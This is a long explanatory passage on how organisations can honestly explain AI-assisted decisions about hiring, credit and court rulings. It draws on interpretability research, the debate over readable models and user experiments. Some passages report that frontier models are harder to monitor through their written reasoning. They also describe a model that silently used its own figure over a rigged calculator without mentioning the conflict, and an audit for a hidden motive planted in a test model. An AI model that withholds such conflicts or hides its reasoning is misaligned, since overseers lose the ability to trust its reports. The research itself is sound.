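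This can be true alongside the findings on hiring and loans, because a preference that changes 3 decisions in 100 has little effect on how well an observer predicts the rest. An explanation can therefore describe the main criteria fairly well and still leave out the factor that would give someone grounds for a complaint. Mayne and colleagues found that sex, race and age were no more likely than other features to be behind misleading explanations of income predictions. Education and occupation, which matter more to the task, were more often the cause. This suggests that models often describe complicated criteria poorly, and is little evidence that their explanations systematically conceal prejudice. But these results are averages over many cases, so they are little help to someone whose own explanation is wrong.

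### Training models to describe themselves

If models have some knowledge of their own workings, training might make their explanations more accurate, but correct explanations to train on are hard to find. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a way to create them for short texts. The method first finds the word that most influenced a classification, such as "hate" in a sentence about waking up early. It then uses that word to write three styles of explanation: one names the word, one blanks it out, and one replaces it with a word that points to a different result. Training on these examples made the models' explanations more faithful.

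*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to describe their internal representations and mechanisms, using the results of other analysis methods as the correct answers. The trained models could describe cases that were not in their training data, and a model generally described itself better than a different model trained to describe it.

Both methods succeed on narrow questions that researchers can answer independently, such as which word mattered most. Researchers have no independent way to establish why a model rejected a three-page CV. Training a model on explanations chosen only because people find them convincing would make its reasons more persuasive without making them more faithful.

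### Turning internal activity into text

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought, and able to complete many more tasks without one. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators that developers should publish, including scores for faithfulness. In their audit, none of the three leading developers covered all five.

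This has increased interest in reading activations directly. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first describes the studied model's activations in text, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

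In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose correct answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that figure, and a separate analysis of its internal activity supported this. If a company's chatbot did the same with a refund calculator, the customer would reasonably assume the figure came from the calculator.

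The descriptions often contain false claims, including quotations that appear nowhere in the input. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the input. In a test with a model that researchers had given a hidden motive, auditors with the tool found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without it. The tool also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads.

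In a case like Lukas's, such a tool could give auditors a lead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the text. A description that mentions gender shows at most that the model detected it. Auditors would still need to test paired CVs to find out whether gender changed the decision.

Karvonen and Marks located the patterns in a model's activations that distinguish race and gender, and shifted each one to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This method doesn't depend on any text. Differences in interview rates then typically fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%. An employer that runs its own model can do this, but one that uses a commercial model over the internet usually has no access to the activations.

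In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, which has proven difficult, and now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving feasible, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. An employer or lender, with much less access and expertise, has even less basis for telling an applicant what a model was "thinking".

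### What to tell the person

An organisation can truthfully tell an affected person that it used a language model, which documents the model received, what task it was given and what result it produced. It can also say whether an employee made the final decision and on what grounds. To do this, it needs a record of what happened in the case. If it changed a detail and ran the system again, it can report what happened. It should not present the model's stated reasons in a letter as the reasons for the decision.

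Lukas's letter might read:

> We have not selected you for an interview. A language model compared your CV with the job description and recommended rejecting your application. Our recruiter, Jonas Weber, then read your CV himself and decided not to invite you. The job requires a forklift licence and he could not find one in your CV. If you have one, please tell us by 20 March and he will look at your application again.

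Lukas can check the reason against the advertisement and his own CV, and he knows whom to tell if it is wrong. The letter is honest only if Weber read the CV and based his decision on the missing licence. If Weber approves every recommendation and takes his reasons from the model's text, the reasons are still generated, even though he signed the letter.

If the employer wants to tell Lukas that the licence affected the model's recommendation, it has to test that claim. It could add a licence to his CV, change nothing else, and run the model twenty times on each version. If the model recommends an interview in 2 runs without the licence and 18 with it, the employer can report those figures in its letter. They show that adding a licence would have helped, but not that the licence was the only factor.

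When a fixed rule settles a case, the organisation can use the rule to justify the decision. Suppose a shop allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, and its language model refuses a customer's request for one. An employee or a simple program can confirm that the parcel arrived on 4 April and that the customer asked on 14 May, 40 days later. The shop can then give the rule and the two dates as its reasons for upholding the refusal. But it should not claim that the model applied the rule unless it has checked that too.

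The same care applies to other common statements:

| Unsupported wording | Wording the organisation can defend |
|---|---|
| The system rejected you because you lack leadership experience. | When we asked the system for reasons, it produced a text that mentions leadership experience. We have not confirmed that this affected the result. |
| The system ignores gender. | We tested the system on 1,000 pairs of CVs that differed only in the first name. It invited 34.5% of the women's copies and 31.5% of the men's. |
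| The system relied on clause 7 of your policy. | The system's answer cites clause 7. Our claims team has checked that the clause covers your case. |

Some people will ask to see the model's own explanation. Sharing it can be useful, provided the organisation labels it as generated text, because fluent reasons can convince readers more than they should. If the text says Ana missed a payment when she didn't, she learns which entry to dispute, even if that entry had no effect on the answer. She learns much less from finding no errors, because the model may have used information it did not mention.

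However, a label such as "The system produced this text, but we cannot confirm it" does not meet the legal duty to explain under either the CJEU's standard or the US rules on refusing credit. Ana's lender could instead use the language model only to extract her income, card use and missed payments from her documents, have an employee check the three figures, and then enter them into the formula. The reasons in her letter would then come from a calculation that the lender can repeat.

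## Why some systems cannot be fully explained, and when to use a simpler one

A lender that replaces Ana's formula with a language model makes its decisions harder to explain, and it can reverse this by going back to the formula. Other organisations fail to explain a decision because a supplier has the model, because they kept no adequate record, or because they don't want to reveal what they know. Complexity is only one of these four obstacles, and the other three mostly result from choices, though people often blame them on the complexity of AI too.

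### Four obstacles

A model may be too complex for any short description of it to be both complete and true. This is likely for a model with 2,500 interacting variables, such as Upstart's. The obstacle is technical, although the organisation chose the model. The software around the model also makes its decisions harder to explain. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that a deployed system has so many technical and organisational layers that no single person or company fully understands it.

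An organisation may be unable to explain a decision because a supplier controls the model. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that several companies may each control a part of an AI-assisted decision, such as the model, the data or the software that connects them. An employer that has to explain a rejection may see only the CV it sent and the score it got back. Because this obstacle is contractual, the employer could have insisted on reasons for the scores, access for testing and notice of changes before it bought the system, though a small firm may not have the bargaining power.

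The organisation may not have kept adequate records. According to Piernot, companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system may behave differently in autumn than it did when the company tested it in spring. If a lender has overwritten the version that refused Ana, no expert can run her case again. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* points out that AI systems don't store information about their decisions automatically, and that deleting this information saves space and protects privacy. Organisations can choose to keep records, but failing to do so can make a decision technically harder to explain later.

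Finally, the organisation may know the reasons but withhold them to protect trade secrets, other people's data or its fraud controls. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from those that are merely proprietary. It places COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, in the second group, because COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it.

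A bank that published the exact pattern of transfers that triggers an account freeze would help fraudsters avoid it. This justifies withholding the pattern, but not which records the bank used or whether an employee checked them. Rudin doubts that the risk of gaming justifies secrecy in general, because in a well-designed system people can improve their score only by improving what the score measures. Her argument works better for loans than for fraud, where the model has to rely on warning signs that a criminal can hide. In the EU, a company that withholds information as a trade secret must let an authority or court decide what the person may see.

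### Brevity and accuracy

Suppose a complex system refuses 100 of 1,000 loan applicants. The rule "approve everyone" would match 90% of the system's decisions but would not explain any of the refusals.

A longer rule matches the system's decisions more closely. Suppose 70 applicants have two or more missed payments, and the system refused 60 of them. The rule "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments" agrees with the system 95% of the time. It differs on 50 people, 10 whom the system approved and 40 whom it refused for other reasons. If the rule also refused anyone who uses more than 90% of their card limit, it might account for 25 more refusals but contradict 5 more approvals. Agreement would rise to 97%, but 15 refused applicants would still have no explanation, including Ana, who has one missed payment and 70% card use. Covering all 15 would take more rules and exceptions, and the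 explanation could end up nearly as long as the model.

An organisation that reports how well an explanation matches its system should therefore give the figure for refused applicants separately. Here the three rules match 0%, 60% and 85% of refusals, well below their overall figures of 90%, 95% and 97%.

Even a rule that predicts every refusal may not describe how the system works. Rudin's example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it in the data. A rule that cites race could then predict the scores well without being faithful to the calculation. (The scores could still be unfair to Black defendants, but that is a different claim.)

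These limits apply to describing the whole model, but a true statement about one case can be short however complex the model is. For example, if the lender has run the model without Ana's missed payment and got an approval, it can tell her that in one sentence.

### A formal limit

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, puts the trade-off into mathematical form. The model f and the explanation g are both functions from inputs to outputs, and g is accurate to the extent that its outputs match those of f. The complexity K(g), known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that calculates g. With a complexity limit of k, the smallest achievable error is

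ε(k) = inf { error(f, g) : K(g) ≤ k }

where "inf" means the lowest value that the errors reach or approach. The error can be either the average difference between f and g or the largest difference for any input.

Rao proves that if g is simpler than f by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise, g's shorter program would also calculate f, so f would not be as complex as assumed.

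The guarantee is weak because the single input on which the explanation and the model differ might be an applicant who will never exist. Program length is also an imperfect measure of what people can follow. A few lines of code can scramble data in ways no one can understand, while a long table of points is easy to use one row at a time. Rao's definition requires an explanation to imitate the model, but the CJEU requires only an intelligible account of what the organisation did with one person's data.

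Rao also shows that, for a given complexity limit, the average error of the best explanations of small regions around individual cases is no higher than the worst-case error of the best explanation of the whole model. This is because the explanation of the whole model can also be used for each region.

The paper concludes that regulators must restrict what AI models can do, tolerate some error in the explanations or accept explanations that people cannot understand. The proof is based on an explanation's largest error on any input, so it does not rule out a short explanation that is right for nearly every real applicant. But it does show that a law could not sensibly require a short, perfect explanation of every model.

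### Explaining a system from its past decisions

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, address the lack of access instead. Their method needs only past inputs and outputs, so an auditor can use it without running the supplier's model. It looks for functions fⱼ such that

C(x) ≈ F( G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) ), with the sum over any set of known features

C(x) is the system's output, and G is the starting guess before anything is known about the person. fⱼ(xⱼ) is how much that guess should change once feature j is known. For yes-or-no decisions, F turns the total into a probability. The software fits the functions once to all the records, hiding features at random so that the estimate is reasonable whichever features are available.

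In a test on predictions of court rulings, the method took 1,160 seconds to produce its first explanation and less than 0.1 milliseconds for each one after that. SHAP, which has to run the model many times for each case, averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. The method also resisted the attack that hides discrimination from LIME and SHAP. In each of the ten experiments, it identified the hidden feature as the most important in at least 89% of cases, while the rate for LIME and SHAP exceeded 5% only once.

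Rawal and colleagues also repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup. Auditors without access to a model often train a second model to imitate it, called a mimic, and explain the mimic instead. The team built several mimics with accuracies between 69% and 72% and got different explanations from them, so a company could dispute an audit by pointing to a mimic with a different explanation. Their own method gave the most weight to whether the product was an Amazon brand. It also showed that it mattered whether Amazon was the seller, which the earlier analysis had missed. But the method fits an additive model, so a company might still dispute its settings.

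The scores show which features help predict the output, not which ones the system used. The method can score features that the system never received, such as race, so a high score for race might only mean that the system used postcodes. Rudin sees the same problem in ProPublica's analysis. The method can give an auditor something to investigate, but a lender should not use it to tell Ana why it refused her. The method also doesn't help if nobody kept records.

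### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin proposes avoiding black boxes in high-stakes decisions wherever possible. An organisation that explains a black box with a second model has two models to check, and the second may misrepresent the first. If people can read the first model, its own calculation is a faithful explanation.

Her central claim is that this usually costs little or no accuracy when the data consists of meaningful features in a table. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that software derived from data, which predicts arrest within two years for:

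- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts reoffending, and a short list of readable rules had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. Cynthia Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well as black boxes on the competition data, and one of the readable models won a prize.

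She suggests this may be because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, though they may disagree about individual people. A large set of such models probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a theory that would explain her experience, and doesn't claim that a simple model always exists.

Readable models also make mistakes easier to find. If 1% of the entries on a form with 130 factors contain a typing error, about 73% of forms have at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant can check three facts much more easily than 130. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see the omission in a readable model. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on fixed data. Being able to interpret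 the results helped Rudin's team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

Companies have little reason to offer readable models, because customers won't pay for three rules they could apply themselves. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. This seems more practical, because nobody would have to decide in advance what counts as equal performance, and organisations would have to try the alternatives.

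### How readable models explain themselves

A scorecard adds up points. Suppose Ana applies to a lender that requires 60 points:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Income | under €30,000: 0; €30,000 to €54,999: 20; €55,000 or more: 40 |
| Card limit used | over 75%: 0; 40% to 75%: 10; under 40%: 30 |
| Missed payments | two or more: 0; one: 15; none: 30 |

Ana gets 20 + 10 + 15 = 45 points. If she has the table, she can check the addition and see that reaching the top band in any row would be enough. The lender doesn't have to choose a comparison group or decide which factors to list. But the bands are crude, since someone who earns €54,999 gets the same points as someone who earns €30,000.

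A decision tree asks a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question. A tree might ask whether the applicant has missed a payment and, if so, whether she uses more than half of her card limit. Ana answers yes to both and the tree refuses her. Those two answers are the whole explanation, and her income played no part. To keep trees and rule lists short, software can minimise

share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of conditions

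With λ = 0.01, an extra condition is worth adding only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

z = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(card use) + f₃(missed payments)

Ana's original formula is the simplest kind, in which each feature's curve is a straight line. In a more flexible version, income could count heavily up to €45,000 and hardly at all above that. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns such curves from data using many small decision trees, and can add terms for selected pairs of features. To explain a decision, the lender looks up one value for each feature and each selected pair.

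None of these models shows why the lender is entitled to treat high card use as a risk, which is the justification Górski asks for. A scorecard is also still a black box to Ana if the lender keeps it secret.

### Images, opaque features and size

A points table for images would be useless because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin instead proposes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of other clay-colored sparrows. These similarities determine the result, and the networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. People can see which parts the network matched, but not why those parts counted as similar. For free text, an organisation can extract facts and put them into a readable model, as Ana's lender could with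 her documents. However, it may extract the wrong facts or lose information that the model has no feature for.

A readable formula also doesn't help if its features are opaque. Revolut's linear model has a simple form, but its inputs are unnamed numbers. A scorecard item such as "device risk: 20 points" is also opaque if the risk figure comes from another company's black box. A useful test is whether the affected person could check each feature's value herself.

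Readable models can also grow too large to follow. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that decision trees become cumbersome with many features. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, counted the parts that a reviewer would have to inspect in several types of model, and found about as many in EBMs as in black boxes. But one decision uses only a few of these parts. An EBM with 20 features and 10 feature pairs needs 30 values for one applicant, which an employee can look up. That is still too many for a letter, so the lender has to select the main ones, but the values are exact.

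### How much accuracy readable models lose

Krishnamoorthy compared models on 24 real datasets, including some on credit risk, using a measure called AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome, such as a default, higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. LightGBM and XGBoost combine many decision trees and count as black boxes. RuleFit and Krishnamoorthy's own method, IAIML, are compact, readable models.

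| Model | Average AUC | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 |
| IAIML (better of two versions) | 0.9002 | 140 |

EBMs were as accurate as the black-box models, and the compact models' AUC was about 0.01 lower. Scores varied far more between datasets than between models. All six models scored relatively low on some datasets, including those on credit card defaults and reoffending, which suggests that the available information limits such predictions more than the choice of model does.

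Other comparisons differ on how much accuracy is at stake:

- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, a real loss.
- *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that EBMs ranked above XGBoost on a collection of datasets where the task is to predict a number.
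- *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 credit-scoring methods, in which combinations of models gained 3 to 5 AUC points. It also describes hybrids that add selected effects from decision trees to a logistic regression.

Linear models like Ana's do worse than LightGBM on *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that ranks methods by Elo, a rating system based on pairwise contests. Linear models scored 919 and LightGBM 1,532. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%, so with a 613-point lead LightGBM should win about 97% of the time. Elo doesn't measure the size of each win, but the benchmark also reports that the best method's error was on average 30.6% lower than that of linear models and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's.

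The best black boxes have since improved. Foundation models for tables learn from many datasets before making predictions on a new one. *TabAbax* (2026) lists one, Kumo-Tabular, that won 94.6% of its contests in a field of 99 methods on 51 datasets. An EBM that matches LightGBM may therefore still perform much worse than the best black box. But not all foundation models perform well. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.703 and 0.764 for nine of them on credit data, a spread at least as wide as the gains in the 2015 benchmark.

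Nobody can tell in advance which readable model will do best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines did best overall, but for yes-or-no outcomes most of the other methods performed so similarly that a dataset's properties did not predict which would do best. The methods that search for the simplest models also took much longer to train.

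*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* challenges Rudin's conclusion. Its predictor built from the black box's explanations was nearly as accurate as the black box itself, so an organisation could keep the accuracy and lose little of what a readable model would have shown. This is a fair reply when the aim is to understand a model in general, but an individual applicant can't know from a small average gap whether her own explanation is wrong.

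### Whether AI faces a double standard

Human decisions are opaque too. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a 2019 argument by Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan that people may hold machines to a standard of explanation that humans sometimes fail to meet. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of a hiring committee, which may report that a candidate lacks relevant experience but never describes what happened in its members' brains.

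Demanding an account of every weight in a model would hold AI to a higher standard than people, but most people who ask for an explanation want something else. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that they ask for justification, and ask for more of it when the stakes are high, as in court. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* bases the demand on the affected person's autonomy, which an opaque procedure can threaten even when it works excellently. The demand applies equally to human and AI decisions, so it is not a double standard. A hiring committee that cannot give its reasons should improve its procedure.

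There are also reasons to ask more of AI than of humans in some respects. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* accepts that this may be right in some situations, and that it may be possible to ask more of humans in others. A lender can run a model again with one figure changed, but it can't make a loan officer forget Ana's file and judge it afresh. A single model can also repeat the same mistake for thousands of applicants. A loan officer, however, can answer questions nobody foresaw.

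The objection is strongest when the alternative to a black box is unaided human judgement, which may be less accurate and no easier to explain. It is much weaker against Rudin, because her alternative is another model.

### When a simpler model should replace a complex one

An organisation can settle most cases by answering these questions:

- **Has it seriously tried a readable model?** The comparison is fair only if the readable model gets the same data and similar effort. Since the best method is hard to predict, the organisation should try several.
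- **Which decisions would change?** AUC does not answer this. The lender should compare both models at its actual threshold. If the complex model avoids 12 defaults a year at €5,000 each, it saves €60,000, which the lender can weigh against the cost of mistakes it would no longer notice. It should also count the people whom the simpler model would wrongly refuse.
- **Can affected people check the features?** If not, a readable formula gives them little.
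- **Can an employee work through a real case and get the same result?** This is a better test of readability than the type of model.
- **Will the organisation disclose the model, or at least the part that decided the case?** Replacing a secret black box with a secret scorecard helps auditors but not applicants.
- **How much harm does a wrong decision do, and can anyone reverse it?** Serious harm is a reason to want a model that people can check, but also a reason to want the more accurate one.

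A readable model suits Ana's lender because it has three features that she can check, and a black box would add little. A lender whose model uses 2,500 variables should have to show how much better it performs than a good scorecard or EBM at the lender's own threshold, and switch if the gain is small. A hospital that uses AI to find tumours on scans may have no readable model of equal accuracy. If the black box finds tumours that the readable model misses, patients are better off with the black box and a doctor who checks its results.

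## What people understand from explanations and what they do with them

An exact explanation can still fail if Ana misreads it or doesn't know what to do with it. Experiments with people show how often this happens, but they measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Ana may understand that a missed payment counted against her. She may catch an error, such as a missed payment that was someone else's. She may feel that the lender treated her fairly, and she may act, for example by asking for a correction. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. If a courteous letter leaves Ana feeling well treated, she may not check the missed payment.

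*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies and reports that the field has no agreed framework for what to measure. Most papers measure understanding, trust and performance. A high trust score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the system is trustworthy.

### Early experiments

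In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested with 30 people a prototype that gave nutrition advice. One group got no explanation, another got a real one, and a third got one that contained no information. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The study was small, but it showed why trust is a poor measure of understanding.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model, and showed only some of them how the model worked. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output, so they understood it better. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

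In 2021, Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but did not improve their results.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found an exception in a study where an AI system suggested the exits to mazes. People followed wrong suggestions less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and skip explanations that take as much work as the task.

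### People who use AI advice

Most later experiments also concern people who receive AI advice on a task, like the employee at Ana's lender. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined the results of 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing results from different tests. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

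The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. This can be reconciled with Bansal's result. If an AI system is right more often than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their average score, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad. The finding also comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

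Feedback may matter more than explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 earlier studies. Where participants got explanations but never learned the correct answers, people working with AI did worse by 0.31 than the better of the person or the AI alone. Where they got both explanations and correct answers, they did better by 0.3, although this estimate comes from few results and is compatible with no benefit. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately. Ana's lender would find it hard to give its employees such feedback, because they eventually learn whether approved borrowers repay but never whether refused applicants would have. Ana sees only one decision, so she has little chance to learn from feedback either.

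Explanations written by language models have had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not make them more accurate.

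Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose a task that participants could hardly check. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates follow from the accuracy figures for the five groups of 25 people:

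| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Only the arguments for and against clearly improved both figures. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a fall from 53% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

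In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the same type of explanation can work on one task and fail on another. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

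In another of their experiments, 80 people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw an explanation written by an expert got 55.5% right, and those who saw one from a language model got 72.5%, which was better than the AI alone. Even the best group corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

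A reader can check a verbal argument against the text of a question, but has more difficulty checking a description of abstract shapes or a solution to an advanced physics problem. Vasconcelos's maze results also fit this pattern. If the pattern holds generally, an explanation will help Ana catch errors in her own data, which she knows, more than errors in the lender's reasoning.

### People who imagine that the decision is about them

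There are fewer studies of affected people, and most use imagined decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 8,860 UK adults. Participants imagined being five different credit applicants. For each applicant, they saw the person's true details, the decision and an explanation, then chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

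Two decisions were correct and three were mistaken refusals. In the first mistaken refusal, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. The second was based only on debt collection accounts and left out the applicant's income of £180,000 and her low card use. The third left out an income of £280,000.

The first explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with the average. The others showed only the factors that the algorithm used and how they counted, with increasing detail. The first three columns of figures give the share of participants who challenged each mistaken refusal:

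| Explanation | Wrong data | One factor decided alone | Income ignored | Confident they could challenge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data, with averages and sources | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Factors used and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| The same factors, with averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same again, with the exact rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

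Nearly everyone caught the wrong entry, which they could check against the applicant's details. Explaining the algorithm's logic made people worse at catching flaws in that logic, but more confident that they could catch them. Of those who saw the plain list of data, 94% accepted the correct refusal, so the list did not make people object to everything.

Participants who saw the factors were 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to know which one mattered most, but this understanding did not protect them either. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. This would also explain why adding the exact rule did the most damage, though the experiment was not designed to test the idea.

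The result shouldn't lead lenders to hide their reasons. Every group got some explanation, so the experiment cannot show that any explanation was worse than none. Real applicants also have more at stake and more time than participants, and they don't see their true details next to the lender's. But someone who reads an accurate account of the lender's logic may need encouragement to question it.

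### Trust in unfavourable court decisions

In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported that explanations made people less inclined to appeal. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release on the study, 859 UK adults imagined that a court using AI had ruled against them. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

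People's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they learned how it had reached its recommendation, but on average they still leaned towards appealing. Feeling respected by the court accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

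A general description of how an AI system works lowered people's intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself, which lowered it by 0.93. Most of the drop probably did not come from people learning that their own ruling was sound, because a general description contains almost no information about whether a particular ruling is right. This resembles the early result on empty explanations, although the release does not mention a group that was given an empty explanation.

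Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 40% of people appeal, whether or not their ruling is wrong. If explanations lower this to 30% for everyone, 90 fewer people appeal a correct ruling, but 10 fewer appeal a wrong one. If better explanations lead 20% of people with correct rulings and 60% of people with wrong ones to appeal, total appeals fall from 400 to 240, while 20 more people appeal a wrong ruling.

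The release doesn't separate results for correct and mistaken rulings, so the study can't show which of these is closer to the truth. Belton's results give some reason for concern, because more detail about the algorithm's logic reduced challenges to mistaken decisions without changing acceptance of correct ones. A court or lender should therefore not count a fall in appeals as a success until it knows whether people with good grounds still appeal.

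Feeling fairly treated still matters in its own right, and an explanation can show respect for someone even if it doesn't change what they do. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that people could interpret. But courts have little evidence on how such measures work in practice. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) warns that the justice system in England and Wales is adopting AI faster than anyone can independently evaluate its effects on the public.

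### What helps lay readers

A shorter explanation can make some errors easier to catch and others harder. In Belton's experiment, people caught the wrong entry slightly more often when they had fewer items to review. But the shorter lists left out the data the algorithm had ignored, and people then missed the omission more often. For Ana, a reasonable compromise is to list the few figures the lender used and mention relevant information it did not consider.

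Ordinary sentences seem to help people understand technical output. Marusich and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, in which a language model turned SHAP's lists of contributions into short narratives. Readers given the narratives did much better on objective questions about the model's reasoning. Between 90% and 93% of general users found the narratives more convincing than the raw explanations, though that does not make them faithful. In Marusich and colleagues' own experiment, persuasive wording added nothing useful.

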